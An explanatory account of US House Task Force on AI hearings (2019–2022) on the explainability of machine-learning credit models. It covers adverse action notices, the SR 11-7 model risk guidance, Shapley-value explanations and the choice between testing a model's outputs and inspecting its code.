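# Explainability and model risk in the hearings of the House Task Force on Artificial Intelligence, 2019 to 2022

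## Before the hearings: the duty to give reasons and the 2011 guidance on model risk

The Task Force on Artificial Intelligence was a temporary panel of the Financial Services Committee of the US House of Representatives. Between 2019 and 2022 its members questioned academics, policy researchers and company founders about artificial intelligence in finance. They repeatedly raised the problem that a lender using a machine-learning model may refuse someone a loan for reasons that nobody can readily state, because the model derives its rules from past data instead of following rules written by a programmer.

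Before the hearings, US lenders already had to give refused applicants specific reasons under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) and Regulation B, which implements it. Under SR 11-7, a 2011 Federal Reserve letter, supervisors also expected banks to understand their models and limit the models' errors.

### The Task Force

Maxine Waters, the California Democrat who chaired the Committee, announced the task force on 9 May 2019 and named Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, its chair. *Foster Named Chair of Artificial Intelligence Task Force* (Office of Congressman Bill Foster, 2019) lists four subjects: machine learning in financial services and their regulation, the risks of algorithms and big data, digital identification and fraud, and the effect of automation on jobs. The Committee had voted unanimously to create both this task force and a sister one on financial technology, according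 to a note by the law firm Jones Day, *House Financial Services Committee Creates Task Forces to Examine Fintech and AI* (2019).

Both panels were due to expire on 9 December 2019. The Committee kept the AI Task Force going through renewals, some of them short. Crowdfund Insider's *Fintech and AI Task Forces Reauthorized for 117th Congress by House Committee* (2021) reported a renewal in April 2021. The House Financial Services Committee's *Task Force on Artificial Intelligence Resolution* (2021), from October, ran only to the end of that year. Under the October resolution, the Task Force could hold hearings, investigate, and report findings and recommendations to the full Committee, but it could not send a bill to the House or write rules for lenders.

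Foster chaired the Task Force throughout, while the ranking member, its senior Republican, changed twice. French Hill of Arkansas held the post at the start, Barry Loudermilk of Georgia by February 2020, and Anthony Gonzalez of Ohio in October 2021. In a July 2024 staff report, the House Financial Services Committee counted ten Task Force hearings over the two Congresses.

The parties agreed, at least in general terms, that AI decisions should be explainable. At the first hearing, on 26 June 2019, Foster asked who is accountable if algorithms are "just a black box that nobody can explain". According to the House Financial Services Committee's *Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Hill wanted regulators and firms to understand how a model reaches its decisions, how a bank validates it and what audit trail it leaves. The committee's Republican staff wrote in *The Cutting Edge of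 Finance* (2021) that "AI cannot be a black box for how decisions are made".

### The adverse action notice

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) forbids lenders to discriminate on grounds such as race, sex, religion or age. The power to write the regulation that implements it passed from the Federal Reserve to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) in July 2011, according to the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity (Regulation B)* (2011). Section 1002.9 of the regulation covers the adverse action notice, which a lender must send when it refuses credit or worsens a customer's terms.

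The lender must notify the applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a completed application. It also has 30 days to give notice after taking adverse action on an incomplete application or an existing account, and 90 days after making a counteroffer that the applicant does not accept. Under the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, a consumer's notice must normally be in writing. It must name the lender, the action taken and the federal agency responsible for the lender's compliance, and set out the ban on discrimination. It must also either give specific reasons or disclose the right to them. If it only discloses the right, the applicant has 60 days to ask for the reasons and the lender has 30 days to answer. Business borrowers with revenues above $1 million are entitled to written reasons only if they ask in writing.

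A lender may not simply cite its internal standards or policies, or state that the applicant fell short of a qualifying score, because neither explanation is specific enough. It must give the principal reasons, meaning the factors that counted most. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, sets no fixed number of reasons but states that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. The reasons must describe factors that the lender actually considered or scored, and the lender may not omit a principal reason because it looks odd. If a scoring system penalised the age of the applicant's car, the notice must list "age of automobile", even if the applicant cannot see how that relates to repaying a loan.

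The lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. A notice can lawfully give "length of residence" as a reason without saying that the residence was too short, which can leave the applicant guessing about what to change. But the lender must correctly identify which factors counted and which counted most, and machine learning makes this hard.

The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) requires additional disclosures. A lender that relied on outside information, such as a credit report, must disclose that it did so. If it used a credit score, it must disclose the score and up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if the number of recent inquiries into the person's credit is one of them. These disclosures do not satisfy ECOA, which requires the lender to explain its own decision as well as the score. For example, a lender that refuses an applicant because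 of overdue debts must give those debts as the reason, even if it has disclosed that it consulted a credit report.

### Why a scorecard meets the duty easily

For a traditional scorecard, finding the principal reasons takes only subtraction. A scorecard awards points for each factor, adds them up and compares the total with a pass mark. In the invented example below, the pass mark is 180 and the applicant scores 155.

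| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of applicants just above the pass mark | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit use | 20 | 50 | 30 |
| Length of credit history | 15 | 35 | 20 |
| Recent inquiries | 30 | 35 | 5 |
| Payment record | 90 | 65 | none (25 above) |
| Total | 155 | 185 | 30 |

The reasons, in order, are credit use, length of credit history and recent inquiries. Payment record is not a reason, because the applicant scored above the average on it. The commentary describes this method, in which the lender finds the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average for applicants whose total score was at or slightly above the minimum.

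Under the commentary, a lender may also compare the applicant with all applicants, which can change the order of the reasons. If all applicants average 40 points for credit use, 45 for length of history, 35 for inquiries and 80 for payment record, the shortfalls are 20, 30 and 5, and length of history moves ahead of credit use. Both orders are lawful, as is the result of any other method that gives substantially similar results to either. So even a four-line scorecard has no single correct ranking of reasons, because the ranking depends on the comparison group the lender picks.

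Once the lender has picked the group, though, the shortfall on each factor is fixed. The applicant's history does not affect the points for credit use, so each shortfall comes from one factor alone. The sum of the shortfalls, minus the 25 points gained on payment record, equals the 30-point gap between the two totals.

### SR 11-7

The 2011 guidance addressed a different risk, that a bank might be harmed by relying on a bad model. The Federal Reserve released its *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) on 4 April 2011 as supervision letter SR 11-7, attaching a 21-page text issued jointly with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The text was guidance, not law. It set out what banks "should" do and was meant to be scaled to each bank's size and use of models. It stayed in place until the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*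 (2026) replaced it. It covered fewer lenders than Regulation B does, because the two agencies addressed it to the banking organisations they supervise, while the duty to give reasons applies to creditors generally, including online lenders that are not banks.

The Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) defines a model broadly, as any quantitative method that applies statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories and assumptions to turn input data into "quantitative estimates". The inputs may be expert judgements, provided that the output is a number. The definition covers both a points scorecard and a neural network that estimates the chance of default.

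The agencies identified two main sources of model risk. A model may contain fundamental errors in its theory, data or computer code. A bank may also misuse a sound model, for instance by applying it to a new product or market, or by continuing to use it while customers' behaviour changes. The agencies listed financial loss, poor decisions and damage to reputation, which are all harms to the bank, but their list did not include harm to people wrongly refused because of a faulty model.

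The guiding principle was "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can get a model changed. These people need technical competence, enough standing in the bank for managers to act on their findings, and incentives to find fault, which are stronger when they work separately from the model's builders.

Much of that challenge takes place in validation, the work of checking that a model performs as intended. People with no stake in the verdict should generally carry it out. The agencies divided it into three parts:

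- **Conceptual soundness.** Validators examine the model's design, assumptions, data and choice of variables, and compare it with alternative approaches. Where appropriate they also run sensitivity analysis, changing the inputs slightly to see whether the output moves by an unexpected amount. Changing several inputs at once can expose "unexpected interactions" between them.
- **Ongoing monitoring.** Once the model is in use, the bank checks that its data and code remain correct and compares its results with those of other models. It also tracks how often staff override the model. Frequent overrides often mean that the model needs rebuilding.
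- **Outcomes analysis.** The bank compares predictions with what happened. In back-testing it uses a period that played no part in building the model, at intervals that match the model's forecast horizon. For a model that predicts default within two years, that means waiting to see who defaulted, with early-warning measures in the meantime.

The agencies wanted banks to review every model at least once a year and to reject any model whose faults were too severe to fix. Documentation had to be clear enough for someone unfamiliar with the model to understand how it operates and what its limits are. The same principles applied to models bought from vendors. If a vendor withheld its code, the bank could rely more on sensitivity analysis and comparison with other models, but it still had to validate its own use of the product.

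The guidance did not call for reasons in individual cases. The agencies wrote of back-testing, "The purpose is to test the model, not individual forecast values". An adverse action notice explains one decision about one person, and a lender can write an accurate notice from a scorecard that predicts default badly.

### What machine learning changes

The House Financial Services Committee's *Equitable Algorithms* (2020), a staff memo for the February 2020 hearing, points out that "black box" can describe either a model too complicated for anyone to understand or one that its owner keeps secret. Secrecy is mainly a matter of contracts and access, but a model can be too complicated to understand even when the lender built it and can read every line of it.

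Some of the complexity comes from the number of inputs. A lender using a model with several hundred inputs may refuse an applicant because of small effects spread across dozens of them, and a notice with four reasons will then cover only a fraction of the decision.

Ranking the factors is harder when inputs interact. Suppose, in another invented case, that a model deducts 10 points for heavy credit use alone and 10 for a short history alone, but 50 for the two together, because the pair signals trouble. It deducts 20 for recent inquiries regardless. An applicant with all three loses 70 points. If the lender measures each factor by the harm it does alone, inquiries come first, at 20 points, against 10 for each of the others. If it measures how many points the applicant would regain by correcting one factor, correcting credit use or length of history regains 40, and inquiries come last. Both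 calculations are correct. The 30 extra points come from the combination, so the lender needs a convention for dividing them before it can rank the factors. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, is one such convention. The commentary on Regulation B offers little help here, because both methods it describes assume that each factor has its own score.

For a supervisor, the same interactions make a model hard to test thoroughly. A model with four inputs has six pairs for a validator to test, while one with 500 inputs has 124,750, not counting larger groups. SR 11-7 treated complexity as a source of model risk, and an opaque model's conceptual soundness is hard to judge. Outcomes analysis, however, works much as before, since a bank can compare predicted defaults with actual ones without knowing how the model arrived at its predictions. That comparison can give a supervisor some assurance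 about a model that nobody fully understands, but it does not provide the reasons for refusing a particular applicant.

The Committee's own papers did not always distinguish between these audiences. The February 2020 memo listed what institutions must be able to explain to regulators: why something happened, why something else did not, how they define success and failure, and how they correct errors. An applicant might well ask the first two of those about a single refusal. Staff cited a research programme of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, as the source for the list, not a banking rule. The 2024 staff report defines explainability as a model's results being "interpretable and explainable to users", and "users" could equally mean loan officers, examiners or applicants.

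## June 2019: a lender's software supplier disputes the common explanation methods

Douglas Merrill was one of four witnesses at the Task Force's first hearing, on 26 June 2019. A former chief information officer of Google, he had founded ZestFinance (now Zest AI) ten years earlier. The company sold lenders software for building, checking and explaining machine-learning models. Merrill told members that most methods of explaining such models do not work and that his company's methods do.

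Foster had asked who is accountable for a black box. Bonnie Buchanan, a finance professor at the University of Surrey, wanted policymakers to avoid such models. According to the House Financial Services Committee's hearing record, she warned that deep learning, which relies on many-layered neural networks, gives predictions but little insight into how it uses the variables. Jesse McWaters of the World Economic Forum agreed that complexity could make AI systems opaque, but he saw no need to change the basic principles of financial regulation.

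Sean Casten, an Illinois Democrat, said he had once built an algorithm to forecast energy use by his company's 60 or so customers. It greatly reduced the errors in the revenue forecast, though neither he nor the customers knew how. It did worse on narrower questions, and its forecasts of one customer's chilled-water use in May were "off the charts". Similarly, a lender's model can predict losses well across thousands of loans but poorly for one applicant.

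### Merrill's testimony and the used-car lender

Merrill began with the benefits, saying that lenders using ZestFinance's tools had raised approvals by 10 percent for credit cards, 15 percent for car loans and 51 percent for personal loans, with no increase in defaults. These are the company's own figures, and in his oral statement he did not say how many lenders they covered or whether the increases were relative or in percentage points. A lender that approves 40 percent of card applications would approve 44 percent after a relative increase of 10 percent, but 50 percent after an increase of 10 percentage points.

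He also called machine-learning models "opaque and inherently biased", and gave the example of a used-car lender. The lender's model used two signals that had raised no compliance concerns. Loans for high-mileage cars tended to be riskier, and borrowers from one state were slightly less risky than others. Using its own tools, ZestFinance found that the two signals together predicted that a borrower was African American and more likely to be denied.

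Merrill did not name the lender or the state, and he did not say how accurately state and mileage together predicted race. Jay Budzik, his chief technology officer, made a stronger claim in an article that the company sponsored on the website Emerj. He said that state and mileage can combine into "pretty perfect predictors" of race, which is a lot to claim for two such coarse signals, and he gave no figure either.

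### Dividing a score between two signals

The Shapley value offers a way to explain a model in which signals interact like this. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised it in the early 1950s to divide the proceeds of a game among players who cooperate. In a lending model, the inputs take the place of the players, and the amount to divide is the difference between the applicant's estimated risk and a starting estimate. The calculation adds the inputs one at a time, records how far each one moves the estimate, repeats this for every possible order and takes the average. For a model with n inputs, the share of input i is:

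φᵢ = Σ s! (n − s − 1)! / n! × (v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S))

S is any set of inputs that leaves out i, s is the number of inputs in S, and v(S) is the estimated risk when only those inputs are known. The sum runs over every such S. The last bracket is the change in estimated risk from adding input i, and the fraction in front is the proportion of orderings of the inputs in which exactly those in S come before i.

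Suppose that the used-car lender's model had only the two signals and gave these estimates for one borrower. The numbers are invented.

| Inputs known | Estimated risk of default |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.10 |
| Mileage only | 0.20 |
| State only | 0.08 |
| Both | 0.30 |

Mileage raises the estimate by 0.10 if it comes first and by 0.22 (from 0.08 to 0.30) if it comes second, for an average of 0.16. State lowers the estimate by 0.02 if it comes first and raises it by 0.10 if it comes second, for an average of 0.04. The two averages add up to 0.20, the full difference between 0.10 and 0.30.

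So state counts against the borrower, although on its own it lowers the estimated risk. Separately, the two signals would change the estimate by 0.10 and −0.02, a total of 0.08, but together they raise it by 0.20. The Shapley value splits the extra 0.12 equally, adding 0.06 to each signal's share, so state's −0.02 becomes 0.04.

A compliance officer who saw only 0.16 and 0.04 would not learn that the two signals predict race, because race is not an input and so has no share. Measuring the extra 0.12 would draw attention to the pair, but two signals can predict race even in a model that only adds their effects. To find out whether they do, someone has to compare the signals with the applicants' race or an estimate of it. Such estimates are contentious. At the same hearing, French Hill, the Task Force's senior Republican, complained that the CFPB had used names and postcodes to guess which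 car buyers should receive money from settlements with Honda and Toyota.

### More computations than atoms

Anthony Gonzalez, an Ohio Republican who had worked in technology, asked Merrill how hard it is to build a proper explanation method. Merrill replied that such a method has to compare all pairs of signals, which for a model with 100 signals takes more computations than there are atoms in the universe.

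The claim is wrong for pairs. A hundred signals form 4,950 pairs, which a laptop can go through in moments. An exact Shapley calculation covers every subset of the signals, and there are 2¹⁰⁰ of those, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰. That is still far below the usual estimate of 10⁸⁰ atoms. It would take 266 signals for the number of subsets to exceed that estimate. Merrill may have been thinking of the orders in which 100 signals can be added, about 9 × 10¹⁵⁷, but the formula groups these orders by subset instead of going through them one at a time.

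His practical point still holds after the correction. He told Gonzalez that the calculation must not take "until the sun burns out". A computer that checked a billion subsets a second would need about 40 trillion years, far longer than the roughly five billion years the sun has left.

SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee published in 2017, avoids the full count in different ways for different models. Kernel SHAP, the version that works with any model, runs the model on a sample of subsets, often a few thousand, and fills in the missing inputs with values from other people's records. It then fits a weighted linear equation to the results, whose coefficients estimate the Shapley values. Because of the sampling, two runs can give slightly different answers for the same applicant, which matters to a lender who has to put the answers in a letter. *SHAP in Practice*, a guide to explaining credit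 models, lists a stable result as one of the requirements for daily use.

The version for decision trees doesn't need such a sample. A decision tree is a series of questions, such as whether a car has more than 100,000 miles on it, and each path through the questions ends in a score. Each path involves only a few inputs, and the others don't affect it. The algorithm works down all the branches at once, counting how many subsets of each size would lead down each path without listing them. Many lending models add up the scores of hundreds of trees, and the trees' Shapley values add up in the same way. The number of basic steps grows with the number of trees, the number of end points per tree and the square of the depth. For 1,000 trees with 16 end points each and a depth of four, it is about 256,000.

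Lundberg and colleagues first published the tree method in 2018, a year before Merrill testified that many explanation techniques were "computationally expensive". The method already addressed that objection for tree models, but neural networks still needed estimates or a different method.

### The case against the common methods

ZestFinance had been making its case against rival techniques for some time. Budzik (2018), in *Four Approaches to Explaining AI and Machine Learning*, discussed three of them:

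- **LOCO**, short for "leave one column out", removes an input, rebuilds the model without it and measures the change.
- **Permutation impact** keeps the model but shuffles the values of one input among applicants.
- **LIME** fits a simple linear model to the complex model's results for cases close to the applicant's, and explains the simple model instead.

Zest AI listed its objections in *Here’s how ML underwriting fits within Federal Model Risk Management guidelines* (2019), a set of questions and answers for lenders. The company argued that LOCO and LIME explain a substitute for the lender's model. It also argued that LIME's results are hard to reproduce because they depend on the user's judgement, and that LOCO and permutation impact mishandle interactions between inputs because they change one input at a time.

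The used-car example illustrates the objection about interactions. Removing mileage lowers the estimate from 0.30 to 0.08, a change of 0.22, and removing state lowers it from 0.30 to 0.20, a change of 0.10. These changes add up to 0.32, which exceeds the 0.20 increase to be explained because the method counts the interaction's 0.12 twice.

The company also complained that these techniques use only a model's inputs and outputs and ignore its internal structure. That argument is weaker, because the Shapley formula also uses only the model's estimates for different sets of inputs. The tree algorithm uses the internal structure to compute the answer quickly.

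SHAP handles interactions, so ZestFinance made a different argument against it. Hill placed the company's essay "Clarifying Why SHAP Shouldn't Be Used Alone" in the hearing record. In a post that Emerj quoted, Budzik objected mainly to the scale on which SHAP explains a model. Many models calculate in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds of default, which Budzik called "margin space". Lenders convert that result into a score and make decisions in "score space". Budzik wrote that SHAP explains the margin-space result, and that the top five reasons a lender works out there will probably differ from the top five in score space.

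This can happen because equal steps in log-odds are not equal steps in probability. Going from −5 to −4 in log-odds raises the probability of default by about one percentage point, while going from −1 to 0 raises it by 23. An invented model, for example, has three inputs: a late payment, recent inquiries and a short credit history.

| Inputs known | Log-odds | Probability of default |
|---|---|---|
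| Late payment | −2 | 12% |
| Inquiries | −3 | 5% |
| Late payment and short history | 0 | 50% |
| Inquiries and short history | 0.8 | 69% |

With three inputs, the gap between the Shapley values of the late payment and the inquiries is the average of two comparisons, one without the short history and one with it. In log-odds, the late payment's effect is larger by 1 in the first comparison and smaller by 0.8 in the second, so its Shapley value is 0.1 higher. In probabilities, its effect is larger by 7 points and then smaller by 19, so its Shapley value is 6 points lower. The applicant's letter would therefore list the two reasons in a different order depending on the scale used.

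The example depends on an interaction between inputs. If a model adds the inputs' effects in log-odds and the lender compares the applicant with a single reference case, both scales rank the inputs in the same order. SHAP also works on probabilities, because v in the formula can stand for a probability. Some modellers prefer log-odds because they usually fit these models on that scale. Budzik's objection is therefore a sound warning about how to use SHAP, and the essay's title, which includes the word "alone", claims little more than that. Merrill went further when he told the Task Force that most explanation methods "don't actually work".

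Academic critics have raised a problem that also applies to ZestFinance's own methods. The formula requires an estimate of risk when some inputs are missing, but a lending model normally expects all of them, so someone has to decide how to fill in the missing ones. *Statistical Aspects of SHAP* (Herren and Hahn, 2022) attributes SHAP's difficulties largely to this choice and to how many of the possible combinations of inputs the user estimates.

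In the used-car case, the lender could fill in a missing state by drawing from all borrowers, whatever their mileage. When inputs are closely related, this can produce impossible borrowers, such as a 20-year-old with a 30-year credit history. The lender could instead draw only from borrowers with similar mileage, but then an input the model ignores can receive a share of the score because it is correlated with one the model uses. A lender that listed such an input in an adverse action notice would break the rule that reasons must be factors it actually considered.

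Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues argued in 2020 that fixing these mathematical problems adds complexity, such as the need to work out which inputs cause others. They also doubted that Shapley values give people what they want from an explanation. An applicant may want to know what to change, but cannot tell from a share of 0.04 for living in a particular state whether moving would help.

### How the company later defended Shapley values

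By late 2020 the company was publicly promoting Shapley's approach. In an opinion piece for American Banker, it compared a model's variables to basketball players and called Shapley's methods "perfect" for identifying the principal reasons for a denial. Zest AI's white paper *Model Explainability* (2025) goes further, presenting Shapley's mathematics as "the only defensible way" to explain machine-learning decisions.

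The white paper also describes the company's tools more fully than Merrill did at the hearing. Zest AI uses "proprietary extensions" of SHAP and maintains that they keep the properties that make the explanations valid. For neural networks it uses integrated gradients, a related technique that tracks how the score changes as the inputs move from a reference case to the applicant's values. The company says it used Shapley values long before Lundberg's 2020 paper on trees. If so, the 2019 dispute was much more about how to apply Shapley values to a credit decision than about whether to use them.

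To show that its reasons are accurate, Zest AI describes a test on an invented applicant, Marie, whose main reason for refusal is recent delinquencies. The tester replaces her delinquency figures with those of approved borrowers and runs the model again. Her estimated risk falls from 58 to 27 percent, and delinquencies drop off the list of main reasons. The company reports that, on a real model, such replacements improved the score by 15 to 53 percent, depending on the reason, and moved the reason 5 to 16 places down the ranking.

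The change in score is useful evidence because it comes from the model itself and shows that the stated reason mattered. But the published results cover only the reasons the company's method picked. A notice must give the factors that counted most. To check that it does, the tester would also have to replace the factors left off the list and see whether any moved the score further. The change in ranking is weaker evidence because the same method produces the ranking before and after. An outside research organisation, FinRegLab (2022), later evaluated tools from Zest AI and six other companies.

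### A proposal to update the 2011 guidance

Merrill's second request to the Task Force concerned SR 11-7, guidance issued by the Federal Reserve and the OCC. He said that machine learning was rare in lending when the guidance was issued, so it did not directly cover how to build, validate and monitor machine-learning models. He submitted a short list of questions and answers that suggested updates. ZestFinance had published questions and answers on the same subject on 30 May, the same month that the OCC told bank managers to be able to "explain and defend" their modelling decisions.

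Many of the answers in the May document would not have changed the existing guidance. Zest AI pointed out that the guidance already covered machine-learning models, did not forbid them and set no limit on the number of variables. Regulators could still have reassured cautious banks by saying so, and the company wrote that many lenders were waiting for clarity.

Other answers would have changed what validators do. One concerned the sensitivity analysis that SR 11-7 recommended. ZestFinance argued that changing inputs one by one gives wrong results for models with interactions, and that trying every combination is impossible. It recommended techniques from "game theory, multivariate calculus, and probabilistic simulation" instead. The criticism of one-by-one testing is fair, but SR 11-7 had already advised changing several inputs at once in 2011. Shapley values come from game theory, and integrated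 gradients come from calculus. The company also called LOCO, LIME and permutation impact unsuitable. If the regulators had adopted this answer, they would have endorsed the kind of method that ZestFinance sold.

The company's proposals on monitoring were less tied to its choice of method, although it also sold monitoring tools. It wanted banks to track eight things, from missing data to default rates, mostly automatically. One was the mix of reasons given for decisions, because a sudden shift could mean that the applicants or the model's logic had changed. Another was how approvals, denials and defaults differed between groups protected by discrimination law, which banks would track in real time. SR 11-7 had defined model risk by the harm to the bank, whereas these two checks would have extended routine model monitoring to the reasons given to applicants and unequal treatment of them.

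Hill asked how Congress could get the regulators to begin a rulemaking on the update to SR 11-7. The agencies could have revised it without a rulemaking, since it was guidance. Merrill answered that his team had met almost all the regulators and had not found them hostile to innovation. He said companies most needed certainty and that "even a small push" from Congress would help. Hill favoured sandboxes, in which firms test new products under a regulator's supervision.

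Merrill saw no need for Congress to regulate machine learning in finance as a whole, because the regulators already had the authority they needed. But he told Foster that there "must" be an audit requirement for lending algorithms, with agreed standards both before a company builds a model and after. He left open whether Congress or the regulators should impose it. Nicol Turner-Lee of the Brookings Institution, the fourth witness, asked Congress to modernise the civil rights laws, including ECOA, to protect people from discrimination online.

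## 2020 to 2022: whether to inspect the model or test its results

Merrill had told the Task Force that lending algorithms must be open to audit, but had not said how far auditors should look inside them. Members took up that question on 12 February 2020, at a hearing on bias in financial algorithms. Barry Loudermilk, by then the senior Republican, said they had "not yet gotten deep into what algorithm explainability really means". According to the House Financial Services Committee's record, he proposed that programmers keep full records of what goes into a model during training, ranked by importance. He compared this to credit scores, where it is easy to find out what raises or lowers a score. He said records were only a starting point, especially for complex algorithms.

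Such a ranking would help a validator, who judges the model as a whole, but it would not supply the reasons for an adverse action notice. The input that matters most across all applicants may have counted in a refused applicant's favour, as payment record did in the scorecard described earlier.

### Foster's question and the answers

Foster compared lending with high-frequency trading, where firms guard their source code and tell regulators to look at the record of trades instead. He asked whether a similar record would be enough for lending, or whether regulators would have to look at "the guts of the algorithm".

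Philip Thomas, a computer scientist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, said the choice between inspecting a model and testing its results depended on the definition of fairness. If a rule forbids a model to use race, a regulator may need to look inside the model, because other inputs can make it act as though it used race. A regulator can check compliance with a limit on error rates without looking inside.

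Thomas's own research included a test of algorithms' results. His team used entrance exam scores to predict university applicants' grades. Three standard algorithms predicted grades that were too high for men and too low for women, with a total gap of about 0.3 grade points. An algorithm designed to limit the gap kept it below 0.05, with a small loss of accuracy. The team needed only the predictions and the students' actual grades to measure the gap.

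A lender seldom has the equivalent of actual grades for everyone, because it never finds out whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. Rayid Ghani of Carnegie Mellon University raised this data gap later in the hearing. Michael Kearns, a computer scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, said that truly unbiased data would require something like granting loans at random for a time, which rarely happens. An outside tester can therefore count each group's refusals but has to estimate how many were false rejections, meaning refusals of people who would have repaid.

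Kearns still favoured output testing. He argued that removing race from the inputs does not prevent discrimination, because a postcode is a good statistical proxy for race. He preferred to forbid discriminatory results and allow the model any inputs. He told Foster that black-box testing could go "a long way", though "it is always better to be able to see source code".

He also gave an example of a disparity that a regulator would miss by reading only the model's code. Studies had found that Google sometimes showed advertisements for science and engineering to fewer women. This happened because other advertisers paid more to reach women in the ad auction, not because of the model that predicted clicks. A test of the outputs would detect the disparity whatever its cause.

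Ghani wanted explanations for a different purpose. He said people need the right explanation to know when to overrule an algorithm's recommendation. Kearns pointed out that many lending decisions are fully automated, so nobody is there to overrule them. Loudermilk suggested an appeal in which a person could review the machine's decision. The reviewer would need the kind of explanation Ghani described, and the applicant would need one to decide whether to appeal.

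When Loudermilk asked about a forensic audit trail, Ghani said that companies should disclose the whole trail, not just the code or the data. The trail would cover what the system was meant to achieve, how its builders turned that aim into technical requirements, whether the system met them and whether it still does. Under SR 11-7, regulators already expected banks to document and monitor their models in much the same way. The trail could help a supervisor find where a model went wrong, but it need not contain the reasons for any particular refusal.

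### What output testing leaves out

Output tests can reveal that a lender refuses one group too often, even when every input looks harmless, but interpreting the result is harder. Loudermilk asked about a study in which lenders turned down 19 percent of Black borrowers. He asked how anyone could know that the figure was wrong. Makada Henry-Nickie of the Brookings Institution answered that it was difficult to say without looking at the algorithms. She said that similar refusal rates for all groups would not trouble her, but that a model that systematically refused minority borrowers because of their race would.

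The limits are more serious for an individual applicant. Kearns told the Task Force that the definitions of fairness under discussion protect only groups. A Black applicant who is wrongly refused a loan has only the "consolation" of knowing that the lender wrongly refuses white applicants at the same rate. He dismissed definitions that guarantee anything to individuals as little more than "a theoretical curiosity".

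Suppose two groups each contain 1,000 applicants who would repay, and a lender refuses 100 of them in each group. The false rejection rate is 10 percent for both, so the lender passes the test, but it has still refused 200 people by mistake. Each is entitled to specific reasons, which the test results don't provide.

A lender can find the reasons without reading the code. "Black-box testing" can mean studying a record of past decisions, as with Foster's trading firms, or running the model on new cases. A lender who can run the model can change only an applicant's credit use and see how much the score changes. Kernel SHAP works this way, using many such changes, and needs no source code. A record of decisions is not enough, because two models can refuse the same people for different reasons. To write an accurate notice, a lender must be able to run the model freely, which is more access than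 Foster's trading records would give but less than full inspection.

### The 2021 request for information and the May hearing

On 31 March 2021 five federal agencies, the Federal Reserve, the OCC, the FDIC, the CFPB and the National Credit Union Administration (NCUA), asked the public how financial institutions use AI. In their *Request for Information and Comment on Financial Institutions' Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), published in the Federal Register, they asked how institutions manage the risks of AI that is hard to explain, and for which uses the problem is worst. They also asked about the limits of "post-hoc" methods, which explain a model after it is built. On adverse action notices, they asked how lenders that use AI can identify the reasons for a refusal, and whether Regulation B is clear enough about what to state.

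The agencies received only 32 comments, four of them from the credit union industry, as an NCUA official later told the Task Force.

Waters raised the request at the next relevant hearing, on 7 May 2021, and asked whether the agencies were doing enough about bias. Stephen Hayes, a civil rights lawyer who had worked at the CFPB, replied that the agencies had been "in learning mode for a few years" and should now give more guidance on testing. According to the House Financial Services Committee's record, he also warned that some machine-learning models may be impossible to explain. He said a lender that cannot explain its model's conclusions should be very hesitant to use it for important decisions, or perhaps not use it at all.

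Although the model risk guidance was not about discrimination, Hayes also thought it made discrimination easier to test for, because it led banks to keep an audit trail and monitor their models. He wanted the agencies to encourage model risk principles written specifically for discrimination.

Dave Girouard, chief executive of the online lending platform Upstart, said his company ran automated bias tests on its model's output for every applicant and sent the results to the CFPB each quarter. By Upstart's own figures, the model approved 32 percent more consumers than a traditional one. Ayanna Pressley, a Massachusetts Democrat, cited an investigation in which consumer advocates alleged that Upstart charged graduates of historically Black colleges more than otherwise identical borrowers. Girouard rejected its conclusions. Both claims could be true. A model can approve more Black applicants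 overall and still charge some of them more because of their college, and a test that compared only approval rates would not detect the higher charges.

Melissa Koide, the founder and chief executive of FinRegLab, wrote in her statement that many explanation tools use a second machine-learning model to explain the first, so a lender has to decide whether to trust the second model as well. She described the tools as new and changing fast, with little independent evidence of how well they worked in lending. She also cited a survey in which industry executives said their greatest challenge in using AI for credit decisions was explaining the results, particularly refusals.

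Some lenders made the model simpler instead. Koide listed three common restrictions:

- **Monotonicity** makes each input push the estimate in one direction only, so that an extra missed payment, for example, can never lower the estimated risk.
- **Sparsity** limits the number of inputs the model uses for a prediction.
- **Simulatability** expresses a complex model as a list of if-then rules that people can follow.

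Lenders often accepted such restrictions even when the restrictions made the model less accurate. They do not remove every difficulty with notices, however. The earlier model that deducted 30 extra points for heavy credit use combined with a short history is monotonic, because each input only counts against the applicant. The lender still has to decide how to divide those points between the two factors.

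### October 2021: seeing the code and understanding it

Foster returned to his question on 13 October 2021, at a hearing on the ethics of AI. He asked whether regulators should judge algorithms by their inputs and outputs alone or search a neural network for "objectionable racist nodes". He doubted that detailed explanations would reassure the public, saying it was not clear that explaining the immune system had helped persuade people to get vaccinated (transcript, House Committee on Financial Services, *Beyond I, Robot*, 2022).

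Meg King of the Wilson Center, a think tank, said that a model's nodes would make little sense to the public even if a company revealed them all, and that opening the model would raise intellectual property and privacy problems. She thought compliance testing could help show that a system was safe and legal. Miriam Vogel, who ran the non-profit EqualAI, would always test outputs, but also thought it important to understand some of what happens inside a model used for a sensitive purpose.

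Sean Casten distinguished between seeing the code and understanding it. He had never understood how his own revenue-forecasting algorithm worked. King described a training exercise in which a model uses about ten variables to predict whether a parcel will arrive on time. Participants change the weight of each variable and see how the prediction changes. Casten replied that this works for a limited number of known inputs, but that he did not know how anyone could audit a neural network with a practically infinite number of them.

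A lending model has a finite list of inputs, and a tester can change any of them. The number of combinations is a harder problem, which the explanation methods handle by sampling or by using the model's structure. Casten's distinction matters more for the code itself, because an examiner can have full access to a neural network's code and weights and still may not be able to tell from them why it refused a particular applicant.

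Loudermilk again called for thorough records of everything that goes into an algorithm. King agreed that records were useful, but warned that code changes so often as developers adjust the weights that it "gets pretty complicated pretty quickly". For notices, a lender needs a narrower record of which version of the model made the decision and what data it used about the applicant. Without both, the lender cannot reliably reconstruct its reasons after the model has changed.

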